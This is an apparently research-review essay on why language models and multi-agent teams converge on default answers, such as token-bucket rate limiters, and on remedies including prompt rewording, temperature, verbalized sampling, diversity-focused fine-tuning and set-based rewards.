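Typical rate-limiter teams discussed almost none of the listed trade-offs, yet the seed team's rejected designs led later teams to discuss most of them. The seed team must have been unusual or have worked under different conditions, and the paper doesn't explain which.

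The irrelevant document is the best evidence that artefacts do more than supply things to talk about. It contained nothing about rate limiters but still added 0.358, about half as much as the list of rejected designs, so something other than copying must have made those teams discuss more.

Other research suggests that irrelevant text can make answers more varied, but usually not by this much. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, gave four models 100 requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors", 100 times each, with and without a random word or sentence in front. With a random word, the median number of different names or items per request rose from 18 to 35 for Google's small Gemma 3 model, but only from 16 to 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using ten random words instead of one did not significantly change the variety of the Gemma model's answers.

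A whole document might have a stronger effect than a word, and a design task differs from a list of actors. The sentence that introduced each artefact could also be responsible. If the prompt said the irrelevant document came from a previous team working on the same problem, that claim alone could have led the agents to discuss whether to reuse earlier work, which is one of the six trade-offs. Running the task with the sentence but no document would show how much the sentence contributed.

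Coverage has a different problem when the prompt prescribes a design, because it can count following instructions as a failure to explore. The scheduler's ten trade-offs include whether to use a central coordinator and whether workers should ask for jobs or receive them automatically, and the strong prompt settles both. Coverage fell by 0.15 between the open and strong prompts, or one and a half trade-offs per run. If most teams discussed those two questions under the open prompt but not under the strong one, that could explain the whole drop. Vigraham doesn't report which trade-offs teams stopped discussing.

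In this situation, the user may have wanted low coverage. For example, a developer who has already chosen a central coordinator gains little from five agents debating the alternatives.

### Can a habit be stronger than an order?

If Vigraham's distinction between soft habits and hard constraints holds in general, a model should follow an explicit instruction even when it conflicts with the model's usual behavior. Other studies can test this prediction.

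Small models often give the correct answer even when instructed to give an incorrect one. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave five Qwen3.5 models the same multiple-choice questions twice, once with an instruction to choose the correct option and once with an instruction to choose an incorrect one. For the questions each model answered correctly under the first instruction, they measured how often it gave the same answer under the second. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, did so 71% to 96% of the time across three sets of questions. The largest, with 27 billion, did so 0.5% to 4% of the time.

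Larger model size did not completely eliminate this tendency. In another task, the models had to give twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. On one of the three problem sets, the 27-billion-parameter model gave the ordinary, undoubled answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model.

Reasoning models can also replace an unusual problem with a familiar one. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, made small changes to well-known maths problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer applied. In one puzzle, the rabbits were permanently infertile, so the population could never grow. A reasoning model treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile and solved the classic rabbit-breeding problem instead. Another prompt stated that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, and the model interpreted this as a typo.

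To exclude misreadings, Jang and colleagues also measured accuracy in only the attempts where the model interpreted the new condition correctly early in its reasoning. On modified competition problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B was right in 49% of these attempts, and a related Qwen model that had not been trained to reason at length was right in 59%. Each figure is uncertain by about seven percentage points, so the ranking is tentative, but both models often failed to follow a condition they had interpreted correctly.

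*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tested 1,012 instructions that go against common habits from fine-tuning, such as instructions to write advice without lists or code without comments. Claude Sonnet 4, the model in Vigraham's teams, scored 64% on the English questions with reasoning turned on. It scored 81% when asked for code without comments but only 21% when it had to correct a faulty question. Reasoning generally helped on this test, unlike on the modified maths problems.

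Models have improved since those tests, but they still break some instructions. *MultiVerse* (2026) tested tool-using agents on tasks with added instructions about behaviour. The most common violations involved the content and format of replies, when to ask the user for clarification, and procedures such as avoiding unnecessary tool calls. GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of the instructions about clarification and assumptions. In the multi-turn tasks, annotators kept adding instructions until a reference model failed, so the overall violation rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

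The instructions in these studies mostly conflict with a model's habit of being correct or following convention, which makes them a harder test than a choice between two valid designs. A model told to build a leaky bucket would probably do so almost every time. But compliance varies even among valid approaches. A model mostly ignored the less common strategies that Jangra and Muresan named, while the search orders that Hou and Tang stated often changed the answer.

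"Soft" and "hard" therefore don't correspond neatly to training and instructions. Some habits persist despite direct instructions against them, and some instructions barely change the answer. Instructions and artefacts also both reach the model as tokens in its prompt. Developers train models to give some of that text priority, but models don't always do so. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites earlier research in which models followed formal rankings of instructions unreliably and responded more to signs of authority or expertise.

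Part of Vigraham's claim is still very plausible. A model trained to follow instructions should give more weight to "use this design" than to a previous team's notes, as a good engineer would. But the experiment doesn't establish that the two kinds of convergence involve different mechanisms rather than preferences of different strengths.

### What the author acknowledges, and the lack of a replication

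Vigraham acknowledges several limits. All the agents were copies of one model at one temperature (0.5) and in one team size, so other models or settings might give different results. The experimenters wrote the lists of trade-offs themselves, and other people might write different ones. The judge was the same model as the agents, which could bias its scores, so having people check some of the runs would help. Wider discussion also doesn't necessarily lead to a better system. Vigraham limits the findings to design tasks, and expects relevant context to help with writing or debugging code.

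No one appears to have independently replicated the study. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists June 15, 2026 as the retirement date of Claude Sonnet 4, weeks after the paper appeared, so an exact replication is no longer possible through Anthropic's own service. If Vigraham kept the original records, researchers could still rescore them. They could label the algorithm in each of the 140 rate-limiter designs to see whether the artefacts changed what the teams built, without any new runs.

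### An experiment that would decide

A better experiment would use the rate limiter for every comparison, because artefacts are known to affect how teams discuss it. Models would be given no instruction, told to use a token bucket, or told to use a leaky bucket. Since the token bucket is the default, comparing the three conditions would help distinguish obedience from habit.

Each of these prompts would appear with no artefact, an irrelevant document, a list of reasons to reject the token bucket, or a similar list for the leaky bucket. That makes 12 conditions. The two lists should have the same length and style, so that any difference in their effects comes from the design they argue against. A few extra runs could give the agents token-bucket code without telling them to use it, to separate the effect of an example from the effect of an instruction.

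The main result would be the algorithm in the finished code, which a person can check without knowing which prompt produced it. Coverage could be a secondary measure. Experiments of this kind are practical. *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (Kanamarlapudi and Praveen K, 2026) compared 12 ways of organising teams of models over 520 runs and eight design tasks, with three different models scoring each design. In this experiment, the agents should also come from several developers, since one model's response to instructions may not be typical.

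If Vigraham is right, the list that rejects the token bucket should change many designs when the prompt gives no instruction, but almost none when the prompt tells the model to use a token bucket. That result alone would not be enough to show that Vigraham is right, because a stronger preference is harder to shift whether it comes from training or instructions.

An invented example shows why. Suppose token buckets make up 85% of designs without an instruction and 98% with one, and the list reduces the 85% to 50%. The list has then divided the odds of a token bucket by 5.7, from 5.7 to 1 down to even. Dividing the odds at 98% by the same number gives a share of about 90%. A drop from 85% to 50% and a drop from 98% to 90% can therefore be the same effect on two preferences of different strengths. Detecting the smaller drop reliably would take about 130 runs in each condition; with 20 runs,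 it would usually go undetected. With 12 conditions, that is about 1,560 runs per model, fewer than the 2,700 in Vigraham's study.

The clearest test would start with two equally strong preferences. Researchers could weaken the leaky-bucket instruction, for example to a remark that most implementations use one, and adjust the wording until 85% of designs were leaky buckets, matching the unprompted 85% preference for the token bucket. They could then give the teams a list of reasons to reject the leaky bucket, and compare its effect with that of the matching list against the token bucket. If the preference from training fell and the one from the prompt did not, and this held in several models, the two kinds of convergence would differ in how they respond to new text. If both fell by about the same amount, the difference between a trained default and an instruction would be one of strength.

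## Can a model be moved off its default?

Attempts to move a model off its default are possible remedies, and they also provide evidence about what causes the default, as long as researchers check what each attempt left unchanged. If adding a sentence to the prompt changes the default, the model could already give another answer. A default is more firmly established if it stays the same under every rewording but changes after a little extra training.

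### Asking for originality

The cheapest attempt is to ask for something less obvious. Schaeffer and colleagues gave 15 models the plain request "Write a metaphor about" each of 12 topics, along with five rewordings that they had fixed in advance:

- One asked for a creative metaphor.
- Another asked for an original and memorable metaphor without clichés.
- A third told the model to draw on an unexpected domain and promised bonus points for originality.
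- The poet version told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery.
- The last told the model to work out which metaphor most language models would give, then choose a different approach.

Each model answered each version 50 times per topic. The researchers measured variety in three ways and at three levels: within a model, between the models' average answers, and across all the answers together. Each rewording produced more variety than the plain request in 80% to 92% of these comparisons. The poet version had the largest effect. The table shows the poet version's effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the embeddings spread over, and its effective number of ideas.

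| Measure | Plain request | Poet version |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank within a model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank between models' average answers | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Effective rank of all answers together | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Longer answers can't explain these gains, because the wording with the largest gain produced the shortest answers. But the models' average answers moved apart much less than each model's own answers did, and on one of the three measures the averages did not move apart at all.

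Embeddings also change with wording, so Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model assign each answer to one core idea. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of ideas did not rise significantly. The lowest p-value was 0.39, the result when the number rises for eight topics and falls for four. With only 12 topics, at least ten would have to move in the same direction to reach significance, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase. The labelling model also failed to classify 39% to 45% of the answers to the strongest rewordings, up from 20% for the plain request. Some of these may contain new ideas, and others may just be vague.

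The simplest interpretation is that the rewordings moved probability from the leading idea to other ideas the models could already produce. This fits the earlier finding that rarer metaphors appear even with the plain request. It would also mean that this default can be weakened without retraining. The researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were better.

### The second most obvious answer

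Avoiding the obvious answer adds little variety if every model picks the same replacement. Neely (2026), in *When every AI model gives the same advice*, describes an experiment in which Cody Collier asked 65 models from 30 companies everyday questions and collected 127,918 answers. When Collier asked which book would change the user's life, 73% of the answers were *Man's Search for Meaning*. When the question was what to study, 90% were computer science. Among the answers that named somewhere to put $10,000, 98% were an index fund.

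Collier then told the models to avoid the obvious answer, and they switched to the same second answer. Neely gives no figures for how closely they agreed on it, but the pattern resembles Parikh's census, where a request for an unusual fruit mostly produced durian and rambutan. Someone else's recount of Collier's data found slightly different numbers but the same pattern. The models had no system prompt or memory of the user, so answers in an ordinary chat app may vary more.

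An invented example shows why a second default is likely. Suppose a model has learned to associate rate limiters with the token bucket (60%), sliding windows (20%), fixed windows (12%) and the leaky bucket (8%), and its later training in effect cubes these shares and rescales them to total 100%. The token bucket then gets about 95% of the answers. If an instruction rules it out, the other three remain in the ratio 20 to 12 to 8, and the same calculation gives sliding windows 78%. Sliding windows become the new default because the instruction doesn't change the process that turns a modest lead into a strong preference.

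According to Neely, Collier found that the answers did shift when the model was given either specific details about the user's situation or a random number to choose with. Both differ between users. Like the randomised search orders in Hou and Tang's puzzles, the random number adds variation from outside the model.

ModelCompare's *Every AI model has the same “controversial” take on humans* (2026) reports a smaller case of models agreeing when asked for something unusual. ModelCompare asked 12 models three times each for their most controversial opinion of humans. In 29 of 35 answers, the opinion was that people care more about belonging to a group than about the truth, and seven models gave it every time. Someone would have to ask the same models for an ordinary opinion and compare the counts to find out whether the word "controversial" caused this agreement or just failed to reduce it.

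A version of the same instruction is used in web design. Anthropic's *Frontend Design* describes a plugin, with more than 1.1 million installs, that gives Claude design guidance whenever a user asks for a web interface. The guidance steers Claude away from generic system fonts, predictable purple gradients and standard components. It also has Claude decide on the page's purpose, audience and a definite style, such as brutalist or retro-futuristic, before writing any code.

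These two kinds of guidance may have different effects. A list of things to avoid could lead Claude to a second default, where pages have no purple gradients but all share some other look. Purpose and audience differ between projects, so they are more like the details that worked for Collier. Anthropic's description shows that the company considers the default look worth countering, but it includes no counts of fonts, colours or layouts with and without the plugin, so it doesn't show whether a new default has replaced the old one.

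### What it can cost to prescribe a design

A direct order avoids the problem of a second default because it names the answer. But the model may be worse at building what the order prescribes. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) tested this in *Constraint decay* with back-end code, the part of a web service that runs on a server. Every task was to build the same service, which handles articles, comments and user profiles through 19 operations, and only the rules for building it changed.

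Every prompt named a web framework, the library that handles requests. The stricter prompts included up to three more rules: a four-layer architecture, a specific database, and an object-relational mapper (ORM), which lets a program treat database records as objects. A fixed set of 291 checks then tested how the finished service responded. The checks did not cover its internal design, so a low score means the service worked badly, not that it broke a design rule.

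The table averages the results of the eight combinations of model and agent software that passed more than half of the checks under the loosest prompt.

| Rules in the prompt | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Framework only | 78% |
| Framework and one more rule | 67% |
| Framework and two more rules | 53% |
| Framework and all three | 49% |

The loss averaged about 30 percentage points and ranged from 14 to 45. MiniMax-M2.5 scored slightly higher with one rule than without it. GPT-5.2 scored 27% with two extra rules and 48% with three, but it had only 12 runs at each level, so part of that difference could be chance.

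Dente and colleagues counted a task as complete only if the code passed every check and obeyed every rule. Under the strictest prompt, MiniMax-M2.5 running in the OpenHands agent software passed 79% of the checks on average but completed only 8% of the tasks.

Strict prompts move models off their default, but they also ask for more work, so either could contribute to the 30-point drop. An agent with a free choice can use whatever storage is easiest, whereas the strictest prompt makes it connect a particular database through a particular library and divide the code into four layers. Mistakes in handling data caused about 45% of the logic failures. Researchers could separate the two effects by recording the design an agent chooses freely, then instructing an agent in another run to use exactly that design. If performance still fell, the departure from the default could not be the reason.

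The agents' results with different frameworks also hint that defaults matter. The agents did better with Flask than with FastAPI or Django, and models in the study by Twist and colleagues chose Flask for 88% of Python web servers. Models may choose Flask because they have seen more of it and make fewer mistakes with it. But Flask also leaves more of the code's structure visible, which Dente and colleagues think makes it easier for agents, so its popularity may not be the cause of the agents' success.

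An instruction would probably do much less harm with a rate limiter, because the five algorithms are all short and well documented. The study also predates the current generation of models. It is still a reason to test the code as well as count the algorithms, since an instruction could produce five designs of which only the default works.

### Raising the temperature

Unlike instructions, which change the prompt, sampling settings change only how the software draws each token. Banayeeanzade and colleagues showed that good and bad tokens overlap in the model's ranking, so settings that reach more of the good ones also admit bad ones.

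*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026) measured this trade-off on HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises with extra tests. The study ran Qwen3-4B, a small open model, at 12 temperatures from 0.6 to 3.0. At the study's usual temperature of 0.8, at least one of 100 attempts was correct on 85% of the problems. The best temperature, 2.6, raised this to 91%. The rate fell steeply near 3.0, as more of the programs became invalid.

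They also measured how much the working programs differed in structure. They converted each program into a tree of its parts and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another, scaled from 0 to 1. The average difference was 0.072 at the usual temperature and 0.175 at 2.6. Fithian and colleagues conclude that temperature does not recover structural variety, because no setting reached the level of their own training method. But the average more than doubled, so the higher temperature did increase variety on these exercises.

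The useful temperature range varies widely between models and tasks. In Hou and Tang's puzzles, an increase of only 0.5 ruined most of the answers from two models. A developer therefore can't reuse a temperature from another project and has to look for the point where answers begin to fail.

Some sampling methods may not increase variety. Jiang and colleagues called for changes to training partly because answers stayed similar under min-p sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that nobody had shown min-p to increase variety. Its developers ran two studies in which people rated its output, but a reanalysis of those ratings found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, variety or the balance between them. If min-p doesn't increase variety, its failure is no reason to give up on other methods that need no training.

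### Asking for the probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of convergence, also suggest a way round it. Their method, Verbalized Sampling, changes the question from "What is your answer?" to "What are the possible answers, and how likely is each one?" It works in three steps:

1. The prompt asks for several answers, each with a probability.
2. The model writes them out as ordinary text.
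3. A person or a program picks from the list, for example at random according to the stated probabilities.

If asked for several rate limiter designs with a probability for each, the model might list the token bucket at 50%, the sliding-window counter at 20% and three others at 10% each. A program that picks at random using these probabilities would choose something other than the token bucket half of the time, even if the model always builds a token bucket when asked directly for a rate limiter.

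The method relies on the two requests having different typical responses. The most typical response to "Name a US state" is a single well-known state, so training that favours typical responses favours California. The most typical response to a request for a distribution is a list, which can include less common states. The close match between Claude Sonnet 4's lists of states and the pretraining text is evidence that a model retains what it learned about less common answers, and that later training affects which answer it gives when it has to give only one.

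Matching the training text wouldn't necessarily give every option an equal chance. A state that people rarely mention would still get a low probability, and a design that people rarely discuss could be missing from the list. The probabilities a model states are also generated text, and may differ from the ones it uses to choose tokens.

Hou and Tang also tested lists on puzzles, and Jangra and Muresan tested them on contest problems, both without asking for probabilities. In both sets of experiments, lists helped some models but not others. Choosing from a list is useful only if the model can write a good one.

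Fithian and colleagues point out that methods of this kind are also limited because they have to be part of every request. Without them, the model answers as it did before.

### Training a model on its own alternatives

Fithian and colleagues tried to build this variety into the model. Their method, Don't Repeat Yourself supervised fine-tuning (DRY-SFT), has two stages. In the first, the model solves a problem, then sees its solution and writes a different one, then sees both and writes a third, and so on until there are five. In the second, the researchers discard the earlier attempts from each prompt and fine-tune the model on every solution as if it had been the answer to the plain problem. For problems x and solutions y₁ to y₅, the training maximises

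Σₓ Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x),

where p(yᵢ | x) is the probability of the solution given only the problem.

This moves the model's ordinary answers towards an average of what it writes at each of the five positions. In an idealised case, a model that never repeated an algorithm would include each of the five rate limiters once in every chain. Training on many such chains would push each algorithm's share towards 20%, however strong the original default. No person or other model supplies the answers, and nobody checks whether they are correct.

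The researchers applied the method to Qwen3-4B on three sets of coding problems. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain short Python exercises, and DS-1000 contains data-science problems.

| Measure | Version | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt is correct | Original | 75.7% | 66.5% | 35.7% |
| One attempt is correct | DRY-SFT | 73.5% | 64.8% | 29.3% |
| At least one of 100 is correct | Original | 85.1% | 74.9% | 50.7% |
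| At least one of 100 is correct | DRY-SFT | 96.0% | 87.4% | 63.2% |
| Structural distance between working programs | Original | 0.072 | 0.051 | 0.057 |
| Structural distance between working programs | DRY-SFT | 0.264 | 0.286 | 0.308 |

The trained model was slightly less reliable on a single attempt, with a larger drop on the data-science problems, but it benefited much more from repeated attempts. Given 200 attempts per problem, it solved 244 problems that the original model never solved and failed on 37 that the original solved.

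As a control, the researchers trained another copy of the model on five of its own solutions per problem, each written without seeing the others. Its success rate over 100 attempts changed by +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 percentage points on the three sets, compared with gains of 11 to 13 points for DRY-SFT. The gains therefore came from training on the alternatives the model writes when it can see its earlier solutions, rather than from the extra training itself.

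A similar problem can arise in ordinary fine-tuning data, which usually pairs each request with one answer. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) argues that such data can repeatedly show a model the same kind of answer and never show it other good ones, and recommends several answers per request. The control in the DRY-SFT study indicates that even five answers won't help if they all reflect the same default, at least when the model wrote them itself.

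In a separate comparison, even chains of only two solutions raised the success rate over 100 attempts by 8 to 10 points. The metaphor experiments by Fortier and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning strengthens an existing preference more easily than it creates a new one. DRY-SFT fits that pattern, because the model could already write every solution it trained on.

The change also carried over to other problems. A model trained on one half of a set improved on the other half, and one trained only on HumanEval+ did almost as well on MBPP+ as a model trained on MBPP+ itself (87.1% vs. 87.4%). It must have learned to vary its programs more generally, since it had not seen solutions to the test problems.

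Across nine open models, those that wrote the least varied programs gained the most, up to 21.5 points, and some that wrote more varied programs got worse. Fithian and colleagues tested only code, and the structural measure can't show whether two programs use different algorithms. They also leave open whether the alternatives were already in the model's weights or the model worked them out as it wrote each chain.

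### Rewarding a set of answers

Ordinary RLVR gives the same reward to every correct answer, so a model gains nothing by giving a different one next time. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, changed the reward. Their model writes a set of K answers in one response, and its reward is the number of them that are correct:

R = Σᵢ 1[aᵢ is correct], for i from 1 to K.

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A separate format reward encourages the model to give distinct answers rather than repeat its best one. If only one answer is correct, the reward amounts to pass@K, since the model succeeds if any of its K attempts is right.

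The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical diagnosis, Python exercises and questions with some of the background information removed. The diagnosis task gives a patient's symptoms and asks for three plausible conditions. The table compares a model trained to give a set of answers with one trained by ordinary RLVR to give a single answer. They tested the single-answer model both in separate runs and with a prompt that asked for a set.

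| Measure | Single-answer model, separate runs | Single-answer model, asked for a set | Model trained for sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: distinct answers in a set | 62% | 99% | 100% |
| Diagnosis: score for correct answers | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Diagnosis: accuracy of one answer | 50% | 42% | 42% |
| Python: distinct programs in a set | 2.09 | 1.93 | 2.98 |
| Python: correct programs in a set | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
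| Python: accuracy of one answer | 29% | 35% | 49% |

Asking the model for a set of diagnoses made nearly all of them distinct, even without new training. The training mainly made more of them correct. The single-answer model could therefore still produce other answers, and it repeated itself because each run started over from the same prompt. Accuracy on one answer fell from 50% to 42%, which could matter to someone who reads only the first diagnosis.

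The pattern was the opposite for Python. The prompt alone produced no more distinct programs than separate runs, whereas training raised the number to almost three, improved accuracy, and cut response length by more than half. But the comparison may overstate the new method's benefit, because the single-answer model was unusually weak. Qwen3-8B with no extra training got 34% when asked for a set, more than the 29% it reached after single-answer training. Two programs also counted as distinct if their syntax trees differed at all, so some of the extra variety may be small rewrites rather than new algorithms.

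In another version, the model also gives a confidence level for each answer, and training penalises the squared difference between that confidence and the result (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). For a patient with fever who was coughing up blood, one response gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The output resembles the list in Verbalized Sampling, except that here the model is trained to make the probabilities accurate.

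These results suggest that the form of the reward contributes to repetition. They don't show that the model has lost its default, because the default answer can still come first in every set, with the user seeing other answers beside it.

### Adding more agents

A team of agents might produce different answers, especially if each agent has its own role. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. In the main experiments, every agent was a copy of DeepSeek-V3. The agents discussed a topic over several rounds, each reading the discussion so far, and then an editor turned the result into one proposal. The researchers ran 50 separate discussions per topic in each setting and measured the variety of the proposals with the Vendi score. Five experts who compared pairs of proposal sets agreed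 with the score's ranking 87% of the time.

Larger groups added little variety. The Vendi score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven, so the score itself rose only about 6%, from about 3.1 to 3.3.

Roles had a larger effect. Contrary to expectation, groups of experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals, scoring 4.65, and groups of early-career researchers with no leader produced the most varied, scoring 8.08. A language model rated the experts' proposals somewhat higher for quality, 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88. Seniority alone doesn't explain the difference, because in a flat discussion senior roles produced more variety than junior ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to expertise combined with hierarchy, which leads the other agents to agree with a leader instead of criticising the idea.

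The way the discussion was organized also mattered. When the agents wrote down their ideas before seeing anyone else's, a method borrowed from human meetings, their discussions began with much more variety than the standard ones. Agents that worked in subgroups kept up more constructive criticism in the later rounds. Both arrangements limit how much text the agents share. A model's token probabilities depend on everything in its prompt, so agents that have read the same discussion have more similar probabilities than agents that have not, whatever their roles.

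Shared text can't be the whole explanation, because the score compares proposals from separate discussions, and agents in one discussion never read another. If the discussions end in similar proposals, each must be moving towards something that all the agents already favoured. Part of this can happen without any conversation, because voting strengthens a default that individual agents hold only moderately. Suppose each of five agents independently proposes a token bucket 60% of the time, a sliding window 20%, a fixed window 12% and a leaky bucket 8%. If the team builds the most popular proposal and breaks ties at random, it builds a token bucket about 80% of the time.

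Chen and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes mainly from how the agents interact rather than from a shortcoming of the model. Their results with GPT-5.1 fit this conclusion less well, because its proposals stayed in the same narrow region under every role and arrangement they tried. They suggest that its training sets a limit that reorganising the team can't fully overcome. They also tested teams that mixed DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the team structures ranked in the same order.

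The agents in Vigraham's rate-limiter teams never communicated and still settled on the token bucket, which shows how little independence can achieve when a default is strong. Independence would be more useful with the weaker preference in the invented example, where there is a 92% chance that at least one of the five proposals is not a token bucket. But the user benefits only if the team reports all five proposals instead of merging them into one.
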